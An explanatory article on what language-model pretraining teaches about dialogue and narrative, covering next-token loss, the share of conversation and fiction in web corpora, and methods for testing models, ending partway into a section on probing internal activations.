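# What pretraining on large text corpora teaches language models about dialogue and narrative

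## What is pretraining, and what would count as learning dialogue or narrative?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage in building one. Developers collect a corpus, often trillions of words of web pages, books, code and forum threads, and adjust the network until it predicts that text well. The result is called a base model. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude are base models that their developers have trained further to answer requests and behave in certain ways.

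A base model learns whatever it can do with dialogue and stories by predicting text in which people talk and tell stories. Nobody writes rules of conversation or storytelling into the network during pretraining. How much a model learns this way, and how much of an assistant's ability comes from later training instead, are empirical questions. To answer them, we first need to know what the training rewards and which abilities "dialogue" and "narrative" cover.

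### Predicting the next token

Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a passage letter by letter and told them the right letter whenever they guessed wrong. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe pretraining as much the same game, played by a neural network. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which in English are mostly whole words, with some words split into parts. At each position, the network uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is simply the next token.

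The quantity that training lowers is the loss. For a stretch of T predictions Jurafsky and Martin give it as an average of negative log probabilities:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Here wₜ₊₁ is the real next token and the bar means "given". With logarithms to base 2 each term comes out in bits, and researchers call it the surprisal of that token. (Dividing a text's total by its length in bytes gives bits per byte, which allows comparisons between models that cut text differently.)

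Suppose Tom sells his horse in chapter three of a novel. In chapter five, Anna walks into a kitchen full of people and asks where the horse is, and the next line reads: "Sold," said Tom. The table gives invented probabilities for two models, one that uses only Anna's question and one that uses the whole story up to that point. It leaves out punctuation tokens.

| Real next token | What helps to predict it | Probability from the question alone | Probability from the whole story |
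|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | what has happened | 1/64 (6 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| said | what usually follows a quoted reply | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| Tom | who is speaking | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| Average loss | | 3.67 bits | 1.33 bits |

Training pushes a network towards the right-hand column, but it scores only the prediction of each token. Information about the sale helps only by raising the probability of "Sold", and the formula doesn't distinguish a model that maintains some record of the horse from one that relies on a simpler cue.

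A model could get a low loss on its own training text just by counting which tokens follow each context. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, starts from the fact that the loss reaches its exact minimum when, for every context in the corpus, the model predicts each token in proportion to how often it followed that context. If Anna's question occurs 200 times in the corpus and "Sold" follows it 3 times, the ideal prediction for "Sold" is 3/200. But a string of twenty or more tokens seldom appears twice except in duplicated text, so a table of these frequencies usually has only one continuation for it, and the table has no entry for most conversations people type today.

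Izzo compared this table with the Pythia models, an older open family whose training corpus is public. On strings of varied lengths and frequencies from that corpus, Pythia's predictions matched the table almost perfectly in about 20% of cases. The mismatches don't prove understanding, since Izzo attributes some of them to noise in the counts and randomness in training. The table is still a useful baseline, but showing that a model has learned something general about dialogue or narrative requires testing it in contexts where counting can't provide a prediction.

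### Reading without a partner

During pretraining, the network never takes part in a conversation. Its guesses don't affect the text, because the program discards each one and supplies the real token before the next prediction. Jurafsky and Martin call this procedure teacher forcing. If the network had put nearly all its probability on "Stolen", Tom would still say "Sold" and Anna would not react to the wrong guess. The only difference would be a larger loss at that position.

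*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) lists interaction with caregivers, success in getting a message across, and correction as signals that people learn from in addition to prediction. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, have opened a track for such signals. One baseline system in *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) starts with an ordinary pretrained model, whose pretraining loss contains no reward term, and trains it further with a reward from a second model. The organisers trained this second model on talk between children and caregivers to predict when a child's utterance will draw a communicative response.

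Pretraining text is full of feedback between people, although none of it concerns the network's own words. When one speaker in a transcript misunderstands another, the following lines may well include "No, I meant the other one". A network that predicts such lines well must have learned something about how misunderstandings arise and how people mend them.

The loss does not favour good conversations over bad ones. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) analyses 70 chat-log conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. They contain 111 requests to clear up a misunderstanding, of which 28 went unaddressed, as calculated from the paper's percentages. A model trained on logs like these lowers its loss by correctly predicting when people will ignore such a request.

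### The base model and the assistant

Jurafsky and Martin reproduce some early failures of GPT models, which show that a model trained only to predict text can fail to follow instructions. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, the model produced "The small dog crossed the road." Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Both outputs are useless as answers but reasonable as continuations, because "The small dog" reads like the start of a sentence and a page with one exercise on it probably has more.

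Post-training repairs this in several steps. In instruction tuning, developers continue next-token prediction on instructions and responses, but compute the loss only on the responses. In preference alignment, they give the model pairs of responses to the same message, one marked as better, and shift probability towards the better one. The pretraining loss never makes such a comparison. Many developers then add rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

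The two kinds of training are no longer as separate as this suggests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and checkpoints from every stage. The researchers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then ran a "midtraining" stage on another 100 billion. This stage deliberately included instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The result is still called a base model, so if it answers a question well, that ability may come partly from the midtraining data and not only from forum threads and novels.

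Most public observations concern assistants because those are what companies offer. Researchers, too, often have only assistants to study. In the sample of papers behind *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), researchers who used closed models did almost nothing with them except prompt them, and prompting a finished product cannot show which stage of training produced a behaviour. Even open releases can leave out the base model, as Ettinger and colleagues note of Qwen 3 32B. Demand for base models may also have been low. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Model access for third parties* recalls that outsiders could get GPT-4's base model fairly freely, but that most did not care because the assistant was so much more useful.

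To separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, researchers need both the base and post-trained versions of a model. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six open-weight base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. For three of the six, the developers also released checkpoints after each post-training stage, so researchers can see at which stage a change first appears. These models are small, and it is an open question how far the results carry over to large commercial models.

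### What dialogue competence consists of

Conversation takes several abilities, and a model can have some and lack others. Speakers take turns and answer the question they were asked rather than a related one. They keep track of who said what, which gets harder with more speakers. They also check whether they have understood each other and repair any misunderstandings.

Much of this depends on common ground, the shared understanding of a situation that speakers draw on and add to with every utterance. *AI and World Models* (2026) gives examples. "We" may mean the two people talking, or those two and their friend Fred, and a listener can tell which only from the common ground. "Where to?" works as a complete question because an earlier remark has made the speakers' destination the topic.

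When people lack common ground, they ask for clarification. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of someone who asks for "the box" in a room with two boxes and gets the reply "Which one?". *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) treats such requests as one form of repair, in which one person prompts another to correct their own words. Speakers also correct themselves without being prompted, but text chat gives them less opportunity to do so because it makes people take turns sending messages.

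The difference between a chat product and a base model matters for testing because the product's software handles most of the turn-taking. A base model that continues a raw transcript has to produce the speaker names and turn boundaries itself, and it may also write the other person's lines unless something stops it.

Jurafsky and Martin report that current language models are weak at grounding, avoiding clarification questions and making wrong assumptions about what users want. This alone does not show whether pretraining failed to teach the skill or post-training suppressed it. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* raises the further complication that a model may deal with a misunderstanding indirectly in its reply, as a conversation partner would, but fail to identify it when shown the same conversation and asked what went wrong. Success at one task is therefore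 weak evidence about the other.

### What narrative competence consists of

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, define narrative as a structured sequence of events, seen from an agent's perspective in a grounded setting and told by a narrator. They split this into eleven features that annotators can judge, such as access to a character's thoughts, anchoring in a place, and causal links between events. In one of their examples, the narrator walks into an interview room, notices that the panel is twice the expected size, starts to shake and gets through the first question. The passage follows the narrator's experience through a chain of events but says little about where or when the interview happens, so it scores low on place and time. The researchers treat narrativity as a matter of degree because a text can be strong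 on some features and weak on others.

Learning the order of events in a story is different from learning what caused them. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are NLP Models Good at Tracing Thoughts* that readers have to grasp causal relations that go beyond a timeline. If Tom sells the horse and then it rains, the two events are related only by their order. If he sells the horse and then cannot plough his field, the sale explains the trouble, and a reader who misses this has not followed the story, even if they remember the order of events well.

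The order of events can also differ from the order in which a text reveals them. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, use the narratologists' term *fabula* for the chronological events and *discourse* for their telling, and distinguish both from the act of narration, which includes who tells the story and to whom. If the novelist had left the sale out of chapter three, the reader would first learn of it from Tom's reply. No model could then have been confident of "Sold", and a high surprisal there would not indicate poor comprehension. The test of comprehension would be whether the model, after reading the reply, places the sale before Anna's question. Writing a story that withholds such a fact and reveals it at the right moment is a different ability.

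### What a learned preference is

A learned preference is a tendency to favour some outputs or options over others, even when the question is reworded. The term implies nothing about feelings. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, likewise define preferences as stable dispositions to choose, expressly to avoid deciding whether AI systems are conscious.

The stability requirement is meant to exclude mere frequency. Suppose that after the words "Tea or coffee?" the corpus has "Coffee" three times as often as "Tea". A model that reproduces these frequencies will pick coffee 75% of the time, but that alone doesn't show that it prefers coffee, even though we can assign utilities to the two options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that a model's choice of a single token exactly follows the conditional logit model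 from economics, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. On that scale, the utility of coffee is higher than that of tea by ln 3, or about 1.1.

But this arithmetic works for any set of positive probabilities, including those from a simple table of counts. The equivalence provides a way to measure a preference, but it doesn't show whether the preference is about the options themselves or only about that particular wording. The same paper recommends testing whether such a preference is stable before relying on it.

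A natural way to test whether a model prefers tea or coffee is to reverse the order of the options and see whether its answer changes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses similar checks to test 30 models' leaning towards long-term options. It reverses the order of the options, swaps the labels a and b for x and y, and moves the choice into eight different scenarios. Changing the labels made almost no difference for most models, at least at the time horizons used as anchors. Changing the scenario shifted some models by more than 20 percentage points but had little effect on others. For the models that shifted, a result from any single scenario would be weak evidence of a preference.

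Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options and separately estimated each model's bias towards a position, because that bias was large in several models. They also made the models begin or complete the task they had chosen, since a stated choice can differ from an actual one.

A learned preference can still come from the corpus. For example, if the corpus contains thousands of differently worded texts favourable to coffee, a model may favour coffee however the prompt is worded. Base models are harder to test because they continue the words of whichever character is speaking. The same model may have Tom order coffee and Anna order tea, so a test has to keep the speaker the same while varying the wording.

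## How much conversation and story does pretraining text contain?

Language models learn mostly from crawls of the public web, and only a small part of that text is mainly conversation or fiction. In one cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens, stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics make up 1.9%, while comment sections and discussion forums make up 8.3%. Even 1.9% of that corpus is as long as 38,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each, and the Olmo 3 models trained on up to thirty times as many tokens as the whole corpus contains.

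These two figures leave out much of the storytelling and talk, because counting pages by type misses the stories told in blog posts and the many conversations in novels. As Liu and colleagues point out, people also tell stories in journalism, on social media and in everyday conversation.

### From chosen sources to the whole web

Early developers picked their sources one by one. BookCorpus, a collection of free novels by unpublished authors, was created in a 2015 project that matched books with their film versions. The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, combined 22 datasets. One, Books3, contained nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate library. Others contained film subtitles, European Parliament proceedings, American court opinions and Ubuntu chat logs.

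*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists web pages, books and conversation as the usual general-purpose sources, and the conversation often came from Reddit. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a conversation set built mainly from a public Reddit archive, with small amounts of Ubuntu chat, dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, negotiation and persuasion dialogues, and Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles.

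A Reddit discussion branches, because a post can get several replies and each reply can get more. The compilers kept only the longest chain under each post, because chains that share opening comments would repeat text. A model trained on this set therefore gets one exchange per post, from beginning to end, without the other replies. An ordinary crawl of a comment page keeps the comments in page order, so a comment may follow one that it doesn't answer.

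As developers began to need trillions of tokens, they turned to the whole web. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) notes that FineWeb and DCLM, two open corpora of several trillion tokens each, take all their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and come with no summary of their contents. Other open corpora still add chosen sources to their web text. Dolma, which has 3 trillion tokens, combines several web crawls with separate collections from Reddit, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books.

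Since 2023, many publishers have blocked AI companies' crawlers. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of respecting these blocks retroactively. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and dropped every document from a site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. The share of news articles fell and the share of personal blogs rose, but the mix of formats otherwise hardly changed. The share of documents that had a 50-word sequence in common with a *New York Times* page fell from 0.35% to 0.27%, and many of the remaining matches were articles republished on other sites.

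OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts by source for their commercial models, so outsiders don't know how much fiction, forum discussion or transcribed speech the training data contains, or how much licensed text it includes that is absent from public crawls. Open corpora are the best available guide, but developers' filters can considerably change the make-up of a crawl.

### Counting pages by format

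Wettig and colleagues sorted the pages of a web crawl into 24 formats they had defined. They had a large Llama model label a sample, trained a small classifier to imitate those labels, and ran the classifier over the 200-billion-token corpus. Each page received one label, for its most prominent format. The table shows the formats most relevant to dialogue and narrative, before and after two widely used quality filters, which are programs that score pages and keep the highest-scoring ones.

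| Format | Share of the cleaned crawl | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

The FineWeb-Edu filter favours pages with educational value, while the DCLM filter favours pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Excluding blogs, the formats in the table make up 13.5% of the original crawl, 8.6% after the educational filter and 25.5% after the DCLM filter. Two developers who start from the same crawl can therefore end up with shares of conversation and fiction that differ threefold, even if neither intended to change them. The difference is this large partly because the researchers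 kept only about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, and a less selective cutoff would shift the mix less.

The categories are also loose. "Transcripts of speech" includes lectures and speeches, where only one person talks, as well as interviews, podcasts and court hearings. The classifier's labels matched the large model's on about 92% of the pages that the large model had labelled with confidence. This is accurate enough to rank the formats, but estimated shares of 1% or 2% are only approximate.

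### Narrative in Dolma

We can know that 23% of a corpus is personal blogs without knowing how much storytelling those blogs contain. Johnson and colleagues measured storytelling more directly. They scored short passages from Dolma, regardless of page type, on their eleven narrative features and a twelfth that a program calculates.

Five features concern characters: whether the passage presents events from someone's perspective, how central their emotions are, how central their thoughts are, whether their condition changes, and whether they face conflict. Four concern setting: concrete language, sensory detail, anchoring in time, and anchoring in place. Annotators rate these nine from 1 to 5. The last three concern events. Two are the proportions of neighbouring events with a clear order in time and with a causal link, and the third, which is calculated, is the number of events per token.

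The researchers worked in stages, because people can annotate only a tiny part of 3 trillion tokens:

1. They cut documents from twelve Dolma sources into passages of three sentences. They left out code, mathematics, scientific papers, question-and-answer pages and instruction templates.
2. One of the researchers annotated 400 passages by hand, and two other people annotated some of the same passages as a check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they averaged 0.75 for the character features and 0.69 for the setting features.
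3. The language model Gemma 4 labelled many more passages, about 25,000 of them for character and setting. The researchers used its labels to train NarraBERT, a pair of small classifiers that are cheap to run.
4. They ran NarraBERT on about 13 million passages from about 3.7 million documents and averaged the scores for each document. They released the labelled passages as NarraDolma.

For character and setting, NarraBERT's agreement with a held-out half of the hand annotations averaged 0.68. Agreement ranged from 0.52 for sensory detail to 0.78 for perspective, so the results for perspective are more trustworthy than those for sensory detail.

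All five character features score near the bottom of the scale. The typical document reveals almost nothing about anyone's thoughts or feelings. Scores for setting vary more. Many web pages contain dates and place names even when they tell no story, which raises the scores for time and place.

Reddit and Project Gutenberg score high on perspective and conflict but lower on anchoring in time. Wikipedia has the opposite profile. This fits the kind of writing each source contains. A Reddit user describing a quarrel with a flatmate will usually explain how it felt and may never mention the year, while an encyclopedia article about a war dates each battle and describes it from an outsider's point of view. Reddit supplied only 3.8% of the passages in NarraDolma and Gutenberg 2.0% (calculated from the researchers' counts). General web pages and news supplied about 88%.

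Perspective, emotion and thought correlate strongly with each other (0.75 on average) but weakly and negatively with anchoring in time and place (−0.23). A developer who selected passages rich in all three would therefore get slightly fewer that establish when and where things happen.

Documents within a single source also vary a great deal. The researchers divided the spread of scores within each source by the spread across the whole of NarraDolma, so a ratio of 1 means that documents from one source differ from each other as much as documents from the entire corpus. The ratio averaged 0.96 when documents were grouped by source, 0.92 by topic and 0.89 by format. Wikipedia is relatively uniform at 0.68, but Reddit, at 1.09, varies more than the corpus as a whole. Adding more Reddit to a training mixture would raise the average score for perspective but also add many posts that tell no story.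 Johnson and colleagues conclude that developers who want a particular kind of narrative have to select documents within sources.

The study's sample deliberately over-represents narrative. For three quarters of it, the researchers drew only on passages that an earlier classifier had judged more likely than not to be narrative. Comparisons between sources are still informative, but the scores don't show what fraction of Dolma is narrative. Because the sampling favoured stories, character scores are probably no higher in the full corpus than in the sample.

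The researchers also did not train models on different mixtures of text, so the study does not establish that more narrative text makes a model better at following or telling stories. Liu and colleagues list the effect of pretraining on narrative ability as a question for future work. The scores cover only three-sentence passages, which can show that a narrator is afraid but not whether a detail in chapter one matters in chapter ten.

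### Estimates for dialogue

There appears to be no comparable survey of dialogue in pretraining text. Such a survey would measure the number of speakers, whether replies answer the previous turn, and how often people clear up misunderstandings.

The closest available estimate of how much web text is conversational comes from a side experiment in *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by the data-curation company DatologyAI. The company had GPT-4o classify 10,000 randomly chosen web texts, and it labeled about 2.7% of them conversational. The main text gives the source as RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023, but the appendix gives it as C4, an older cleaned web crawl, so it is unclear which corpus the figure describes.

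The classification instructions also use a loose standard for conversation. One of the conversational examples provided to GPT-4o is a pair of questions and answers about the capital of France and its population, all of which a single author could have written.

For a second estimate, the company counted four of the formats from *Organize the Web*: speech transcripts, customer support, FAQs, and question-and-answer forums. Together they made up 3.67% of RedPajama. The company treats this as rough confirmation of the first figure, but the selection is questionable. Customer support pages include troubleshooting guides, which may not contain any dialogue, and the count leaves out comment sections.

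In the 200-billion-token crawl that Wettig and colleagues labelled, the same four formats account for 4.5% of the text, or 12.8% with comment sections included. Whether comment threads count as conversation therefore matters more than the difference between 2.7% and 3.67%. There is a reasonable case for counting them, since people in them answer, correct and misunderstand each other, but some threads are just separate reactions to an article.

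All these estimates come from classifying whole documents or text samples, so they probably miss dialogue that makes up only part of a text. A novel that is half dialogue counts as creative writing, and a news report with quoted exchanges counts as news. The share of dialogue in pretraining text could be well above any of these percentages.

### Written dialogue and recorded speech

Much of the dialogue in a corpus began as writing or passed through an editor. Screenwriters invent the lines in film subtitles. Forum users can revise a comment before they post it, and newspapers tidy up quotes from the people they interview. Editors of official parliamentary reports remove many hesitations and slips. Court reporters stay closer to what was said, but court procedure determines who may speak and when.

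Ordinary talk is less orderly than dialogue in fiction. In a novel, Anna asks where the horse is and Tom says "Sold." In a recording of a real conversation, Anna might start the question twice while somebody talks over her, and Tom might answer with a shrug. A careful transcript would include Anna's false start, but unless the transcriber describes the shrug, the question appears to go unanswered.

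*Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) reports that CHILDES, an archive of recorded conversations with young children, has about 11,000 conversations and 29 million words. The researchers also used TinyDialogues, a set of synthetic conversations.

| | CHILDES (recorded speech) | TinyDialogues (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per utterance | 3.85 | 13.42 |
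| Average utterances per conversation | about 448 | about 14 |
| Distinct words in the set | about 74,500 | about 96,000 |

The recorded conversations have hundreds of very short turns, while the synthetic ones have a few long turns. Part of the difference comes from the children's age, since about 90% of the CHILDES data involves children between two and five. Adults' utterances are probably longer, so the gap between speech in general and synthetic dialogue is smaller than the table suggests.

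Transcripts can also lose structure that a reader needs. The same researchers couldn't give statistics for individual examples in their subtitle dataset because it did not mark where one example ended and the next began. Subtitles also often omit speakers' names, so a model has to infer from the words alone when the speaker changes. Forum pages make this much easier because they usually give each comment a username.

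### Chatbot text

Since late 2022, a new kind of written conversation has appeared, between people and language models. People post these exchanges on public pages, where later crawls can pick them up, and researchers release them in bulk. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains one million conversations that about 210,000 users had with 25 models. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws on ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had made public between April 2023 and October 2025. A version filtered by language holds 129,584 conversations, 94,086 of them with ChatGPT and most of the rest with Perplexity, Grok and Gemini. The same paper uses WildChat-4.8M, which contains conversations collected from ChatGPT users with their consent.

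These numbers describe what is available, but they don't give the share of chatbot text in any web crawl. The released transcripts alone would be a tiny fraction of a modern corpus. If the conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* averaged 2,000 tokens, an assumption made only to show scale, the set would contain 2 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the 5.9 trillion used for Olmo 3. Copies, text extracted from screenshots and articles written with a chatbot would add to this, but they are harder to count because they are often unlabeled.

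Developers deliberately add far more model-written text. One method is to have a language model rewrite web pages in another form, often as questions and answers. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus has a high-quality synthetic subset of 1.5 trillion tokens made by rephrasing web text. Cosmopedia, an open dataset, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that the model Mixtral generated from prompts. In the main comparisons in *BeyondWeb*, 40% of the training tokens for the rival datasets were synthetic. The paper names Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers report using rephrased text or benefiting from it. For Grok, it cites only xAI's June 2025 announcement of a plan to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge".

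Rewritten pages and the published replies of earlier assistants, like the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining, make it harder to trace a base model's behaviour to human writing. A model may have learned from them to answer politely and in full. Researchers who can search the corpus can find and remove this text before they train a comparison model, but they can't search the corpora of most commercial models.

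## How can researchers tell what a model has learned?

A model trained on millions of stories has not necessarily learned to follow one. Researchers can find out what a model has learned in several ways, which support conclusions of different strength. Tests of its output can show that it has an ability, and experiments on its internals can show what the ability depends on. To find out which text the ability came from, researchers have to study the training itself, most directly by training a second model on different text.

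### Scoring text by its probability

The simplest test is to give a language model a text and add up the surprisals of the tokens, using numbers the model computes anyway. To compare models that split text into different tokens, researchers use bits per byte. In plain English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark.

Suppose one model averages 3 bits per token on a novel and its tokens average 4.5 bytes, which gives 0.67 bits per byte. A second model averages 2.4 bits per token, but its tokens average 3 bytes, which gives 0.8 bits per byte. The second model predicts the novel less well, despite its lower loss per token.

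Bits per byte is a good measure of how well a model predicts novels or forum threads in general, but it barely reflects whether the model has followed the plot. In the earlier example of Tom's horse, using the whole story saved 5 bits on the word "Sold". Over a chapter of 20,000 bytes, that is 0.00025 bits per byte, which is less than a model could gain by predicting commas better.

To test a particular ability, researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to two chosen texts. For example, a story might begin, "In March Tom sold his only horse. In April he had a field to plough." One ending fits the story and the other contradicts it. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

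| Ending | Token probabilities | Total surprisal | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He borrowed a neighbour's horse | 1/2, 1/16, 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 | 10 bits | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| His horse helped | 1/8, 1/2, 1/16 | 8 bits | 2.67 | 0.50 |

The model gives the wrong ending a probability of 1/256, four times the right ending's 1/1,024, so the wrong ending has lower total surprisal. But every extra token adds surprisal, which gives short endings an advantage. After correcting for length, in either tokens or bytes, the right ending has lower surprisal.

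The correction introduces another bias, because it favors endings that contain predictable phrases. If the wrong ending continued "and they lived happily ever after", the six extra words might add only 4 bits because the phrase is so familiar. The wrong ending would then average 12/9 = 1.33 bits per token and get the better score again. Researchers who choose the scoring rule after seeing the results can therefore sometimes choose which conclusion the results support.

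A better minimal pair keeps the scored words the same and changes the story, so that the length and familiarity of the ending don't differ. Researchers would score "His horse helped" once after a story in which Tom sells the horse and once after one in which he keeps it. If the ending is no more surprising to the model after the sale, the model has probably not connected the two events. If it is more surprising, the model has responded to the sale, though perhaps only to the word "sold" near the word "horse".

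### Asking the model

Most people test a model by asking it questions. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gave an early account of why the answers can disagree with the probabilities the model assigns to words. Researchers can directly compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". They can also quote those words in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

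Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with three styles of prompt on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and picking the grammatical sentence of a pair. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The prompted answers correlated more weakly with the direct measurements the more the task and the prompt differed from plain continuation.

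Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, since it may only have failed to report it. They compare this to the linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. He argues that people can recover from a slip given more time, whereas a model's output follows directly from its weights and the text before it. Hu and Levy point out that putting worked examples in the prompt, or having the model write out some reasoning first, can correct its errors. That is a fair answer to Katzir, because neither method changes the weights. At least five of their six models had had some post-training, so the gap between what a model has learned and what it reports may well be wider for base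 models.

By 2026 the two kinds of test could rank models in opposite orders. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some questions ask for a missing clause or sentence, and others for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced or a line of dialogue that suits a character in a novel. Each question has at least one real answer from the period and several wrong ones.

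The researchers score the benchmark in two ways. In probability scoring, a model succeeds if it gives the real answer a higher probability per token than the wrong answers. In free generation, the model writes its own answer and another language model judges it. The table compares Qwen 2.5, an ordinary modern model, with Talkie-1930, a "vintage" model pretrained only on text from before 1931.

| Model | Missing text, by probability | Missing text, by free answer | Writing tasks, by probability | Writing tasks, by free answer |
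|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 39.5 | 1.5 | 24.9 | 12.6 |
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 37.4 | 6.3 | 23.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 19.1 | 8.8 | 20.2 |

The two scoring methods use different scales, so only the models' rankings can be compared between them. On missing text, Talkie clearly leads when models are scored by probability, but Qwen clearly leads when they are scored on free answers. GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model scored only on its free answers, reached 93.0 on missing text and 71.4 on the writing tasks.

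Style explains much of the difference. An 1888 medical textbook states that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", while a modern language model calls the heart's contraction "the primary driver" of blood flow. A model can have learned what moves the blood and still give the modern wording a higher probability. Underwood and colleagues report that modern models can score below chance on the longer answers for this reason. Talkie, by contrast, gives period wording a high probability but handles complicated instructions poorly, such as a request to fill a gap in the middle of a passage.

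Free generation also requires only one acceptable answer, which the model may reach after long reasoning. It doesn't show that the model gives sensible probabilities to the many other things a person of the time might have said. Probability scores are therefore more relevant to studying how pretraining text shapes a model's expectations, while free answers are a better guide to what a user will get.

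Multiple-choice questions can also be misleading because a model may recognise period dialogue that it can't write. The researchers took answers that had scored below 0.5 and had the models that wrote them choose between those answers and the real ones. Reasoning models picked the real answer in 71% to 84% of cases.

### Judges, prompts and remembered answers

The Chronologic team used Claude models to judge free answers. On the simpler questions, the judge made the wrong decision in fewer than 5% of checks with known answers. For 346 harder questions, it compared each answer with several references, two at a time. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, then gave each answer a strength θ:

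P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the comparisons between them. One question is what an American military engineer would have said in 1861 about the future of smooth-bore guns. GPT-4o's answer beat two weak references but lost to two stronger wrong answers, and scored 0.16. It probably lost because it treated the triumph of rifled guns as inevitable, which an engineer in 1861 had no grounds to do.

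A machine judge may favor text like its own, so the researchers did not score any of Anthropic's models, and they advise validating a different judge before doing so. Six people also ranked 90 pairs of answers. Two readers agreed with each other on 66.7% of the pairs, and readers agreed with the automatic scores on 68.9%. The sample included many close pairs, but these figures still mean that small differences in a model's score carry little information.

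Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that an automated test of period style was far too easy to pass. The test used a classifier trained to estimate when a passage was written, which is easier than telling real prose from imitation. By the classifier's estimates, GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on prose from 1905–1914 matched the period about as well as a model pretrained on period books. In a second experiment, expert readers saw a real passage alongside three answers from models and had to find the real one. They picked it 56% of the time and chose a fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, where guessing would give 25% for each.

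People aren't a perfect standard either. When three experts judged passages one at a time, they agreed 79.4% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.55 out of 1. People find it easier to compare passages directly than to rate them in isolation, and most questions about whether a story is good or a reply is natural are probably also hard to answer in isolation.

As in tests of preferences, the wording of the prompt can change the result. Researchers need to separate prompt changes that should affect the answer from those that shouldn't. In Chronologic, GPT-5.4's score on writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when it was given the wrong description of the author and period for each question. This fall is desirable because the right answer depends on the context. A similar fall after a switch from "Tell me" to "What is" would mean that the test measures something other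 than historical knowledge.

Finally, a model may have read the answer during training. Hu and Levy guarded against this by including news sentences from March 2023, which were very unlikely to be in their models' training data. The Chronologic team avoided famous books, then removed obscure names from 60 passages and had four models fill them in. None of the 240 attempts was correct. The models' scores on a multiple-choice version of this test were unrelated to their benchmark scores for the same books. The models may still have seen some of the books, but there is no sign that this helped them.

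### Looking inside the model

All these tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. A probe tests whether the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes on, contain particular information. To find out whether a model keeps track of who owns the horse, researchers would run many short stories through it and record the activations at the last word. They would then train a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether Tom still has the horse. If the classifier predicts accurately on new stories, the activations contain the information.

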